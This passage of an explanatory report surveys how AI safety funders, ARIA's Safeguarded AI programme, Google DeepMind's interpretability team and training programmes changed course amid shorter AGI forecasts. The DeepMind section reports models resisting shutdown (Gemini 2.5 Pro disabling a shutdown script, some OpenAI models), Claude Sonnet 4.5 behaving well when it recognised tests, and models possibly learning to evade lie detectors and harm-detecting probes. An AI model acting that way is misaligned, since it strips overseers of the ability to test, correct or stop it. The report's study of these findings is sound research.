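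The budget for farm animals stayed the same and some of the exits were from AI work, although one reader suspected that the money was moving from animals to AI. Good Ventures said it wanted fewer strategies, ones its leaders believed in and had time to engage with. Moskovitz told critics that grants took his attention and caused him worry, as well as costing money. He had thought for a long time about whether to help insects instead of chickens or pigs, was still not convinced, and preferred that a donor who felt strongly about it take over. In October 2025 Good Ventures reversed part of the decision and became open to grants on digital minds and to a wider range of grants on right-of-centre AI policy.

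Coefficient Giving's two name changes in late 2025 were also unrelated to timelines. In October it renamed its Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence programme Navigating Transformative AI because, according to its *AI Program Update* (2025), some people had taken the old name to mean that the funder opposed AI or technology in general. It was not leaving any area of grantmaking or changing how it set priorities. In November the organisation changed its own name to reflect its growing work with several donors.

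Expected new donations are a much larger rival explanation. Oehlsen's second reason for the growth in AI grants was that she expected a wave of donations and wanted organisations to be big enough to use them well. Hiring and planning take time, so money now is worth more to a group than the same money in two years.

The same expectation raised giving in causes where AGI dates hardly matter. In 2024 the organisation directed $87 million to charities recommended by GiveWell, an evaluator of global health charities, and the figure for 2026 is $1 billion. Otis Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, gave almost the same reasons for the increase as Oehlsen had given for hers, which were to meet present needs and to build up projects for future donors. Global health giving through GiveWell grew more than elevenfold in two years, while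 the AI portfolio in the table grew about sixfold. AI grants would probably have risen steeply whatever Berger and Oehlsen thought about timelines.

The new money depends on the success of AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) put the coming funding at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock-market listings. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since listed its shares. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. In late 2025 his stake was worth an estimated $500 million and was held in a non-profit vehicle that will use any large gain for philanthropy.

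### Other funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes grants with money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. It has no documented change of course because of short timelines. The fund gave about $35 million in 2025 and planned to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, according to Shapira's *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*. Its priorities include urgent measures such as speed limits on training runs and a global off-switch, but in 2026 it also ran separate tracks for work on freedom and on fairness, neither of which depends on a date for AGI. Its process is not fast either, as applications closed between April and July and applicants were to hear between September and November.

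Zvi (2025) recalled in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applications when he first helped choose the fund's grants in 2021. In 2025 he saw more good applications than the fund could support. Money limits how much the fund can give, whereas Coefficient Giving is limited by its staff capacity.

The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, between $5,000 and $200,000, to individuals and new projects. In 2026 it was in a "transitional period" and warned of delays. It has not publicly linked this to timelines, and the delays do not suggest that it is preparing for an early AGI.

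Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors. It directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total, and the bulletin's estimate for 2026 is about $350 million. It has therefore grown at least as fast as Coefficient Giving, but there is no documented change in its strategy because of short timelines.

A newer fund, Lightcone Commons, comes closest to making the same change. It plans four rounds a year and promises decisions about two months after applications close. Its organiser, Oliver Habryka, wanted a process that took applicants and evaluators less time, which is a sensible aim on any timeline. In 2024 Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had refused to fund his earlier attempts to bring in other donors and had discouraged him from making them. Moskovitz replied that he too wanted more funders and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. He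 now backs Lightcone Commons, as do Tallinn and the Long-Term Future Fund.

### Why capable groups are still short of money

In May 2026 Muehlhauser appealed for staff, saying that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if he hired one person fewer, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. This puzzled some readers. One, who has sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five groups, including METR and MATS, that could each make good use of another $10 million. That fund hires people for a month or two, and they give away millions on fairly simple judgments. The reader argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop if it doesn't.

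Muehlhauser declined to discuss the groups one by one but gave reasons why a good group might still lack money. Some want other donors to avoid relying on one. Others could use more money, but Coefficient Giving thinks it would do more good elsewhere. The rest have to wait because the staff funded them recently and cannot recheck every grantee every few months, or because they are in the queue. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund answers applications as they arrive, which takes much less time and knowledge than creating an organisation.

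The reasons that concern waiting partly support the reader's point. If the staff already trust a group and only lack time to review it again, a quick top-up seems better than a year's delay. As a reason for caution, a commenter cited Good Ventures' 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit, which the commenter thought looked terrible in hindsight. But more grantmakers might not have prevented that grant, since few people in 2017 foresaw what OpenAI would become.

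Others asked why the organisation could not hire some of the many bright young people who want such jobs. Julian Hazell, a member of Muehlhauser's team, replied in the discussion *What’s the case for hiring more grantmakers* that being bright and young is not enough, and that experienced people are even scarcer. Muehlhauser said several recruits had moved large sums soon after university, but new staff need managers. Another reader remarked that those recruits had all gone to Harvard or Oxford.

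By September the organisation had addressed some of its critics' complaints by shortening investigations, removing approval steps and greatly enlarging some renewals. Oehlsen still described staff time as the main limit and expected to turn down many good proposals.

### Whether slow projects get a hearing

In the same thread, someone who said they were qualified to choose grants for human intelligence enhancement complained that they had asked a couple of people at Coefficient Giving whether it was worth applying and had heard nothing. They wrote that many leaders in AI safety consider human intelligence enhancement a crucial second or third priority after stopping AI or trying to solve alignment. The thread does not seem to contain a substantive answer.

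Project Tailwind is open to unlisted ideas, but its founders must take "a direct shot" at reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and the organisation automatically rejects proposals that do not bear directly on those risks. A project to produce more intelligent people, who might then solve alignment, could easily be rejected on those grounds. It may have a better chance with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, because Tallinn's list of constructive work includes using AI to assist human intelligence. Neither funder is known to have rejected a good proposal of this kind for being too slow.

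Slow theoretical work has done better. Coefficient Giving has funded Tsimerman's institute, Resolution and Kosoy's group, whose work could take many years. Oehlsen said she wanted to keep making progress on "neglected, time-intensive priorities". Such projects may have difficulty later because their funding is tied to AI. Chen asked how exposed safety funders would be if the AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter thought the loss might not matter much, because money would be worth less in that world. That is plausible for urgent work, since a crash would probably mean that AGI was further off. But a fifteen-year project would be worth more after a crash, and it would need money just when donors had become poorer.

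## The change of plan in the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British public body that funds some of Kosoy's work on learning agents, changed course in late 2025 because it expected AI companies to develop, at their own expense, abilities that it had been about to spend £18 million on. None of the organisations above had given this reason.

Parliament created ARIA to fund research at the edge of what is technically possible, where much of the work may fail. Each programme director has wide freedom to change plans, and ARIA (2026) describes its time limits as a way of forcing directors to cut projects that aren't working. David Dalrymple, a software engineer better known as davidad, was the first director of Safeguarded AI. The programme has £59 million, began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027.

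### How the original design worked

Dalrymple expected AI to become too dangerous to put directly in charge of something like a power grid. His design kept the AI sealed off and released only work that had passed a check. ARIA set out the steps in its April 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*.

Experts on a system, such as the engineers who run an electricity grid, first describe it in a mathematical model with help from ordinary AI assistants. The model includes uncertainties, such as tomorrow's wind. The experts then state exactly what counts as safe, for example that the chance of a blackout in any week must stay below a certain figure. A much more capable AI, confined to a secure facility, looks for a way to run the grid and has to supply a proof that its method meets the requirement in the model. The engineers use the method only if a separate program confirms the proof. A more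 cautious backup method takes over if the guarantee stops holding.

A much smaller example shows how such a proof works. Suppose a town draws between 2 and 5 units of water a minute from a tank, which must always hold between 10 and 90 units. An AI proposes to pump in 5 units a minute when the tank holds less than 50, and 2 units a minute otherwise. Below 50, the level cannot fall, and it can rise by at most 3 units a minute. At 50 or above, it cannot rise, and it can fall by at most 3 units a minute. A tank that starts at 50 will therefore always stay between 47 and 53, well within the limits. These two cases cover every possible minute, which no number of trial runs could do, and anyone can check them without trusting the AI or knowing how it found the rule.

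The guarantee covers only what is in the model. If a fire crew draws 20 units a minute and the model doesn't allow for it, the tank runs dry even though the proof is valid. So safety depends heavily on how well the experts have written the model and the requirement.

ARIA called this arrangement a gatekeeper. It hoped that a working example would help build international agreement that people should use powerful AI only in this way.

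### What ARIA planned to pay for

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. The first, TA1, was to build a mathematical language for models and requirements, software to store them and check proofs, and interfaces through which experts could work with AI assistants. ARIA's list of funded projects, *Safeguarded AI*, includes 22 on the language, one of them Kosoy's. The software and interfaces were to receive £14.2 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's grant notice, *ARIA*. A smaller strand studied how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable.

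TA2 covered machine learning. One organisation would receive £18 million to train a leading AI model further so that it could help experts write models, reason reliably from those models, find proofs, and train controllers that came with a guarantee. ARIA thought an AI model with these abilities could do serious harm in the wrong hands, so it barred for-profit companies from running TA2 and universities from hosting it directly. It wanted a British non-profit with excellent security and a board whose only duty was to make sure the technology served the public.

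In TA3, teams would try the whole method in real industries. ARIA had chosen nine teams by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

### The cancelled competition

ARIA ran the TA2 competition in two phases. In the first, it offered up to five small teams a share of £1 million to spend three and a half months on a plan. In June 2025 it opened the second phase, for the £18 million, to anyone. Applications were due by 1 October. They had to be 30 to 50 pages long and show that other funders would add at least £3.6 million if the applicant won.

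In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained why nobody would get the grant. Close to the deadline, he had told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. He had come to think a dedicated team was worth much less than it had been when the programme began, because he now expected general AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon "by default". One of the colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

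The applicants had done a lot of work and got no funding, and none of them is known to have commented in public. ARIA had warned them in April that it might fund nobody, though they presumably expected a refusal to depend on the quality of their plans. ARIA had also asked them to forecast how their results would improve through their own work and through general progress in AI, so it already knew that general progress might produce some of the improvement.

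Dalrymple was comparing new models with his own earlier expectations, so his timelines could shorten even while forecasters were moving their AGI dates later in the second half of 2025. He said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements showed the same thing. He mentioned "shorter timelines to societal change from AI" but gave no number of years.

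### Why the grant no longer seemed worth it

Dalrymple's argument requires other people to produce a few particular abilities before the programme ends in 2027, but it does not require AGI to be close. Suppose a dedicated team could have taught a model to find the necessary proofs by the end of 2026. If general models could do this by the following spring, ARIA would have spent £18 million to have the ability a few months sooner. If they could not do it until 2035, the same money would have provided the ability eight years sooner.

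AI companies have good reason to develop some of these abilities. They train their models on problems with checkable answers, and few answers are as checkable as a proof. They have less reason to teach an AI how a particular water company's pipes behave. The argument is therefore stronger for finding proofs than for writing the mathematical models that the proofs depend on. Others use a similar argument against long-horizon work in general, which is a much broader claim.

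Better AI also makes TA1's tools more valuable, since many AI agents writing proofs need somewhere to store and check them. Dalrymple decided to make these tools cover much more. He planned to release them freely so that AI companies could train their next models with them, which should make those models better at using the tools. He also thought a proof checker would be harder for a model to cheat than ordinary tests, because the model must show that its code is right in every case.

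After the cancellation, ARIA was relying on companies to develop TA2's abilities, which it had considered too dangerous for a company to control, and was offering to help. Dalrymple did not discuss this awkward consequence in the interview. If the companies would have developed the abilities anyway, the cancellation adds little danger, but it removed a non-profit that might have set them an example on security.

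MIRI let its theorists go because it expected their results to come too late, whereas Dalrymple expected TA2's results to arrive in time without ARIA's funding. He could therefore keep the programme's goal and spend the money on TA1, which was, if anything, slower work. Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist and later Dalrymple's successor, calls TA1's theory and infrastructure "long-horizon technical bets", though the programme ends in 2027, so the horizon is much shorter than ten years.

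Time did affect where ARIA would try the tools first. It had designed them for computer-controlled physical systems, such as power grids. Dalrymple widened them to cover ordinary software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents that people need to audit. As a first demonstration he favoured a formally verified firewall, one with a mathematical proof that it protects a connection as intended. Connections for power stations, water systems and air traffic control once ran over dedicated wires but now cross the internet, where attackers can reach them.

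He gave two reasons for choosing such uses. First, with less time before AI changes society, the programme needed to have an effect sooner, and in information technology people find out much faster whether something works. Hackers hired to test a firewall can attack it on the day it is finished, whereas a grid operator would want long trials before trusting a new controller. Second, AI systems were starting to do long research tasks alone, and people would need tools to oversee them.

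Some evidence for the idea came from a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. It had produced formally verified software that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. But proving software correct takes much more work as programs grow, and ARIA hopes AI will remove this obstacle.

### A second reason in 2026

In spring 2026 Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme and Ammann took over as director. In May she confirmed in *Safeguarded AI*, a new statement of the programme's aims, that the £18 million had gone to TA1. She repeated that AI had progressed faster than expected, and added that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead work on making society more resilient.

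ARIA gave a related reason for cancelling the second phase of TA3, which would have applied the method in physical industries. The original plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA says on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that this assumption has proved wrong.

These reasons go further than Dalrymple's interview. He had said that his conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged, but by May ARIA had largely given up hope of persuading the world to put powerful AI behind a gatekeeper. Slower progress would have left more time to negotiate, so timelines partly explain this loss of hope too, along with politics and what companies choose to sell.

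| Part of the programme | Plan in mid-2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, tools | £14.2 million for software and interfaces, besides the theory projects | £18 million more, with all funds allocated |
| TA2, machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | cancelled |
| TA3, applications | two to four areas with working products or trials by the end of 2027 | renamed TA2; £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects |

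ARIA let the nine original TA3 teams finish their first phase and considered extending a few of them. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply chains and was developing tools with industrial partners. The rest will not get the second phase they had been preparing for.

The cybersecurity teams build important software and prove its main security properties, with AI doing much of the work. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they produce. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's short description does not mention a firewall, which Dalrymple had called only his leading hypothesis. A further round of applications closed on 31 October, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. By late November, the staff list on ARIA's page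 did not name Ammann or anyone else as programme director, and ARIA gave no reason.

### Dalrymple's change of view about the danger

Dalrymple had also become much less afraid of AI, which might be another reason for the pivot. In January 2026 he discussed the risk with Vals, a board member of the French Centre for AI Safety who writes under a pseudonym, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*. He thought the present course of AI development would probably lead to systems with good values. He put the remaining risk at 5–8%, which he still considered unacceptable. In July his estimate was below 5%, down from more than 70% in 2022, according to the introduction to *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. An AI model wrote that introduction, which disclosed a conflict of interest.

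Dalrymple said that he had formed this view over the previous year or so, which includes the period when he cancelled TA2. The view may have contributed to the cancellation, since someone who trusts AI models has less reason to contain them. But he did not mention it in the November interview, and his forecast of the models' abilities would be enough to explain the decision. His optimism also rests partly on an unusual philosophical theory that independent minds tend to arrive at similar values. Vals was generally suspicious of making unconventional decisions based on such theories.

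Ammann wrote in May that how useful AI is for this work still depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are, and that her team was monitoring whether it could assume the models would stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

### Whether the models gained the abilities

AI models have become better at programming. Ammann cited a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt, without help, a 16,000-line program for analysing biological data, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. AI has also become good at finding security weaknesses. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA described flaws in the Linux operating system that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

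TA2 was meant to supply different abilities. The evidence is best for finding proofs. Ammann's reading list includes two systems that reason in formal mathematics, one at the level of the mathematical Olympiad. Their developers trained both specifically for proofs, so the systems support Dalrymple's expectation that somebody else would pay for this ability, but are weaker evidence that it comes with general progress. Ammann cited no comparable test of whether general models can help engineers write a sound model of a power grid or train a controller with a guarantee. The second phase of TA3 might have shown whether they can.

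Ammann also wrote that people's ability to verify software has not kept pace with AI's ability to write it. ARIA's staff made the case for the cybersecurity grants in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, where they asked whether AI-assisted proof was ready for critical industrial software and said they intended to find out. The eight projects are the first large test of whether it is. If the cancelled non-profit had started on schedule, it would be about eleven months into a two-year grant and would probably not have settled the question yet either.

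## Google DeepMind's interpretability team and the turn to short-term tests of usefulness

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also dropped a long-standing aim in 2025 and turned to work that would be useful sooner. The change resembles those at MIRI and ARIA, but this team changed course mainly because its favourite technique had done worse than much simpler ones and because it now had better problems to study in newer AI models. Short timelines were a supporting reason.

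### Reading a neural network

Modern chatbots run on neural networks, programs that turn text into numbers and then multiply and add them many times. An automatic training process sets the billions of values a network uses, so no programmer wrote the rules it follows. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside the network. In an interview recorded in July 2025, Wiblin introduced Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, as one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that examines the internal numbers directly. The branch had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

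The most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer a whole model, the way a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. A company that could do this could search the model for deception and be sure it had missed nothing. By the time of the interview, Nanda thought this aim was "probably dead".

One obstacle is that a model seems to store more concepts than it has numbers to store them in, so the concepts overlap. Suppose a model kept its whole state in two numbers. It adds to the first for French, to the second for cookery, and to both for sarcasm, in the proportions 0.6 and 0.8. A researcher who finds the state (3, 4) could read it as three parts French and four parts cookery, or as five parts sarcasm. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each state as a sum of as few entries as possible from a large dictionary. Here it would pick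 sarcasm, even if the numbers came from a French recipe. Real dictionaries can have more than 100,000 entries, and nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check them against.

In April 2024 Google DeepMind said the team's two main goals were to make sparse autoencoders work on larger models and to do basic science on them. At first the team judged its progress by how closely the autoencoders' reconstructions matched the model's original internal states for a given number of active entries. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, admitted that he had not learned much in those months. A smaller error scored better, but nobody knew how small it had to be for the technique to be useful.

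### The test on harmful requests

The team then looked for a task that sparse autoencoders could do better than a method that needs less compute. They chose detecting users who want help with something harmful, even when the user puts the request inside a jailbreak, which is text meant to get past a model's refusals. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the result in spring 2025.

The method that needed little compute was a linear probe. Researchers train it on labelled examples to learn a weight for each number in the model's state, so that a high weighted sum marks a request as harmful. The other method was a probe that could use only one or a few of the autoencoder's dictionary entries. The team expected it to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful concepts has less room to learn accidental features of the training examples.

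The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts given to Gemma 2, a Google model with nine billion parameters (the values set in training). They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other collections, which included jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as those that asked the model to repeat a nasty request in capital letters without acting on it. The team scored the probes on a scale where 1 means that a probe ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

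The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single dictionary entry could not fit the training data. With about 20 entries they fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected them to beat the linear probe. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's rewritten states instead of the originals. Its score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the rewriting had lost information that mattered for new cases.

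The autoencoder did help reveal a flaw in the training data. One of its best entries for telling the two sets of prompts apart responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found flaws of this kind with simpler methods as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same researchers, reported that probes built on sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat ordinary ones, even in difficult conditions. Nanda co-authored the paper, so it is not fully independent support.

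Other groups had got poor results when they used sparse autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model or steer its behaviour. The steering result is disputed. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford web page, lists both the paper that found simple methods worked better and a reply arguing that sparse autoencoders can outperform them.

One reader thought the test on harmful requests was unfair because an autoencoder is supposed to find the model's own categories, which might differ slightly from human ones like "harmful intent". A probe trained on human labels therefore has an advantage. Smith and colleagues had partly conceded this, writing that they were no longer sure even a perfect autoencoder should win. Still, people monitoring a model need to detect things like harmful intent, and a tool that misses them is less useful, whatever the reason.

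The team called the results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a pivot. It was persuaded by how few clear successes had turned up anywhere. It made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and guessed that the field had invested too much in such research. It kept the technique for cases where researchers do not know what they are looking for, and in December 2025 it announced Gemma Scope 2, a successor to the collection of autoencoders it had used in the test.

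### Choosing the task first

Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025. Researchers first identify a way their work could help AGI go well, then choose a goal that would contribute to it, which the team calls a North Star. Since nobody can study future AI systems yet, they then pick a proxy task, which can be measured on today's models and should show progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first and invent new ones only when those fail.

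The team's main illustration is an experiment at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's internal state for a prompt describing a test and for one describing a real conversation, and took the difference. When they subtracted this difference from its internal state as it ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would find cleaner versions of such concepts, but they did no better than this subtraction.

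The 8% figure may include bad behaviour that the researchers caused themselves, because the numbers they subtracted might have contained something related to misalignment. DeepMind's team doubts this but says it is important to check.

DeepMind's own example is a model that seemed to resist being switched off. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems when it learned that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after a polite request not to. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came before everything else, it always complied. The team did not need to look inside the network. Another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation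 does not cover every model.

Researchers can still follow their curiosity under the new approach, but only for a fixed time, which the team aims to keep to two weeks. They must then find a task that confirms they have learned something. If they cannot, they should move on or extend the time once. The team also warns against trusting a proxy too much. A lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" might score perfectly on a test but miss every real deception.

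The Sonnet experiment fits this method less well than the team's account suggests. According to the same statement, the experiment began when Anthropic's researchers wondered what would happen if they made the model believe it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, who leads that group, finds measurable tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the research. In another of his projects, researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found anything. DeepMind's team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgment and early access to new models, which most researchers lack. That may be true, but the Sonnet experiment, the team's best evidence for simple methods, is still weaker evidence for choosing the task first.

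The team's new subjects include working out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or confused, and using linear probes to build monitors that take little compute. Google DeepMind says interpretability can serve these aims without near-complete understanding of a model, because it is good at suggesting explanations, though poor at giving complete or precise ones. Google DeepMind also advertised for a new subteam to make its released models safer with these techniques.

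### How much timelines mattered

The team cites time as a reason for the change. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it thinks AGI within two to five years is likely enough that it particularly values work that would be ready by then. But it says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and it thinks researchers move faster when they can check each one.

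The team mainly attributes the timing of its change to new behaviour in models and disappointing results from reverse-engineering. Models had begun to do things worth studying, such as recognising when they were being tested, that nobody had seen to any serious degree before 2025. In reverse-engineering, sparse autoencoders still left large errors. When researchers disabled one part of a network, other parts often compensated, making it hard to tell what the disabled part had done. Newer models also reason over many steps, with some randomness at each one, while most existing techniques examine a single step. Neither the spring report nor Nanda's talk gave the nearness of AGI as a reason.

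The dates also suggest that short timelines do not fully explain the change. The team lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders in spring 2025, when short forecasts were popular, but published its general argument in December, after forecasters had moved their dates later. Yogesh says in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that slow research into how networks work is hard to win support for when timelines are short. This may explain why the new approach appeals to others, but the team would have had good reason to change its methods even without a deadline. MIRI, by contrast, never reported that its work on agent foundations had failed a test.

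The team gave up less than MIRI did. It dropped complete reverse-engineering as its own goal but said others should continue it as one bet among several. It answered the objection that it was just giving up with "Maybe?", then claimed that the new approach served its real aim better.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself. He compared simple methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger that shows the program's whole state. Simple methods can work, but they can also mislead, especially when a scheming model and an honest one behave alike. He also expected AGI to look very different from present models, and argued that people who fix a model's behaviour without knowing why the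 fix works cannot tell when it will stop working.

The team had already addressed the second point. It expects the first dangerous systems to resemble today's models if AGI comes soon. If AGI comes later and looks different, much of what interpretability researchers now study may not apply to it either. Timelines matter more to this argument than they did to the pivot itself, since a long wait gives general knowledge more time to become useful.

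Gao agreed that researchers need feedback, but thought ambitious work already had it. Researchers look for a circuit, the small set of parts in a network that performs a particular job, and test it by replacing the activity of everything else with an average. If the network still does the job, they have probably found the right parts. A well-known circuit from 2022 for a simple behaviour contained more than two dozen large components, each with 64 smaller channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the result in a day. But the group trained new, small models to be easy to read, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Gao thinks his methods could be extended to existing models and hopes to make a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

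Gao and DeepMind's team both want researchers to measure their progress. Gao's test can show that an explanation is correct, but DeepMind's team wants to know whether the explanation lets anyone do something new, and would judge ambitious work by that standard too. One commenter doubted that full understanding was possible, because a model absorbs more detail about the world than a person could hold in mind. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious if Gao would settle for less.

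Another commenter defended long-term interpretability research. The commenter argued that if a company trains a model until a lie detector stops going off, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to lie in a way the detector misses. Researchers who understood why the model lied could try to correct the cause directly, so their methods might remain useful for longer. The commenter thought such research should count as promising if it could succeed with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI, and that there might be enough time.

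Academic researchers objected to the team's attitude to curiosity as well as to its methods. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, points out that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people built them and can inspect every part. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, compared the field to Venice in 1609, where glassmakers were selling spectacles and Galileo had just impressed the senate with a telescope that could spot distant ships. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, with no practical purpose, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had thought about astronomy for years and knew what he hoped to learn, and Bau agreed and revised his text. With that correction, the example supports curiosity with a purpose, which is close to what DeepMind's team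 recommends, though Galileo's purpose was to understand the heavens.

The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and that some of the field should pursue it, though its members disagree about how much. The team expects researchers to do too much undirected research because they enjoy it, but says it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that only 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability.

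No known result from either side in 2026 settles the argument. One reader of the team's statement warned that simple methods may work partly because current models do not guard against them. Only tests on more capable models can show how long these methods will keep working. Researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability are still far from their goal. In January 2026 a post that linked to both statements presented a collection of models that remained uninterpreted despite having fewer than 1,500 parameters, compared with about 117 million in GPT-1.

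## Shorter training and research programmes

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers could change methods within months because they already knew how to do research. Newcomers have to learn first, which takes up a large part of the time they have if AGI is only a few years away. Even so, training programmes on the whole did not become shorter as people came to expect AGI sooner. BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit that runs introductory courses, added much faster versions, citing the speed of AI progress. ARENA, an engineering bootcamp, became shorter and then longer again, for reasons that had little to do with when AGI might arrive. MATS, the largest of the research fellowships, cut two weeks from one cohort and restored them for the next.

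### The usual route

Newcomers usually start with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour course that meets online in small groups led by someone from the field. People who want to do technical research may then go to a bootcamp such as ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), where they spend up to five weeks in London learning to build, train and test AI models. The next step is a fellowship of about three months, in which each fellow works on a project under an experienced researcher. Fellows who do well can often stay for another six to twelve months. After that they look for a job or a grant, or begin a doctorate, which takes about five years.

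Few people take every step. In a January 2026 Cognitive Revolution interview, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said that the median fellow is 27. A fifth of fellows have no bachelor's degree, and about 15% already have a doctorate.

The course, the bootcamp, the fellowship and its extension would take about ten to seventeen months back to back, but in practice there are long gaps between them. MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 programme on 6 September 2026, nineteen weeks before the programme begins on 19 January. Taking BlueDot's course in six days instead of six weeks saves five weeks, so quicker admissions could save more time than a quicker course.

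### Which programmes changed length

BlueDot Impact's first very short course ran from 2 to 6 December 2024, for three hours a day. In *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course*, BlueDot explained the course by writing that AI was evolving fast and so was the need for capable people to shape it, but it did not say when it expected AGI. By April 2025 BlueDot also offered the *AI Governance Fast-Track*, which took about 15 hours over five days, and it kept its 12-week governance course for people who could not spare that much time in one week. Its technical course now has the same content at either speed.

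ARENA's second run, in May and June 2023, lasted six weeks. In *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall called it quite expensive and thought they could keep most of its value on a much tighter budget. They also planned to break up a four-day chapter on training very large models, which participants had rated below the others. The next run, in January 2024, lasted four weeks. Cost and quality probably explain the shorter length, though O'Rourke and McDougall did not say so directly.

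That September, ARENA lengthened its programme back to five weeks to add a week on testing models for dangerous abilities. The staff thought such tests had become crucial to the field and knew of no good teaching material on them. ARENA kept this length, with an optional first week, for its ninth run in autumn 2026.

Participants seem content with ARENA's five-week length. Of the 26 who finished the summer 2026 run, 20 said the length was just right and six said it was too short, mostly because they wanted time to review the material. On average, they estimated that learning it alone would have taken 9.6 weeks. Applications closed eleven weeks before the bootcamp began, so a disciplined applicant could have learned the material alone in that time. But one participant said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work.

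MATS ran for 12 weeks in summer 2026. Its first autumn programme, later that year, ran for 10 weeks. MATS added it as part of a move from two cohorts a year to three, in order to train more people, but did not separately explain why it was two weeks shorter. The winter 2027 programme is back to 12 weeks.

Most fellows stay much longer than this. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which about 80% of recent applicants for it have received. A fellow who gets one spends 8 to 15 months in the programme. Kidd also said MATS was considering a residency of one to two years for senior researchers.

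MATS kept these long options even though Kidd plans around a median AGI date of 2033 and gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2028. He thinks people should worry most about the early dates because they would leave less time to prepare, but he compares MATS to an index fund, which spreads its money over many companies instead of betting on one.

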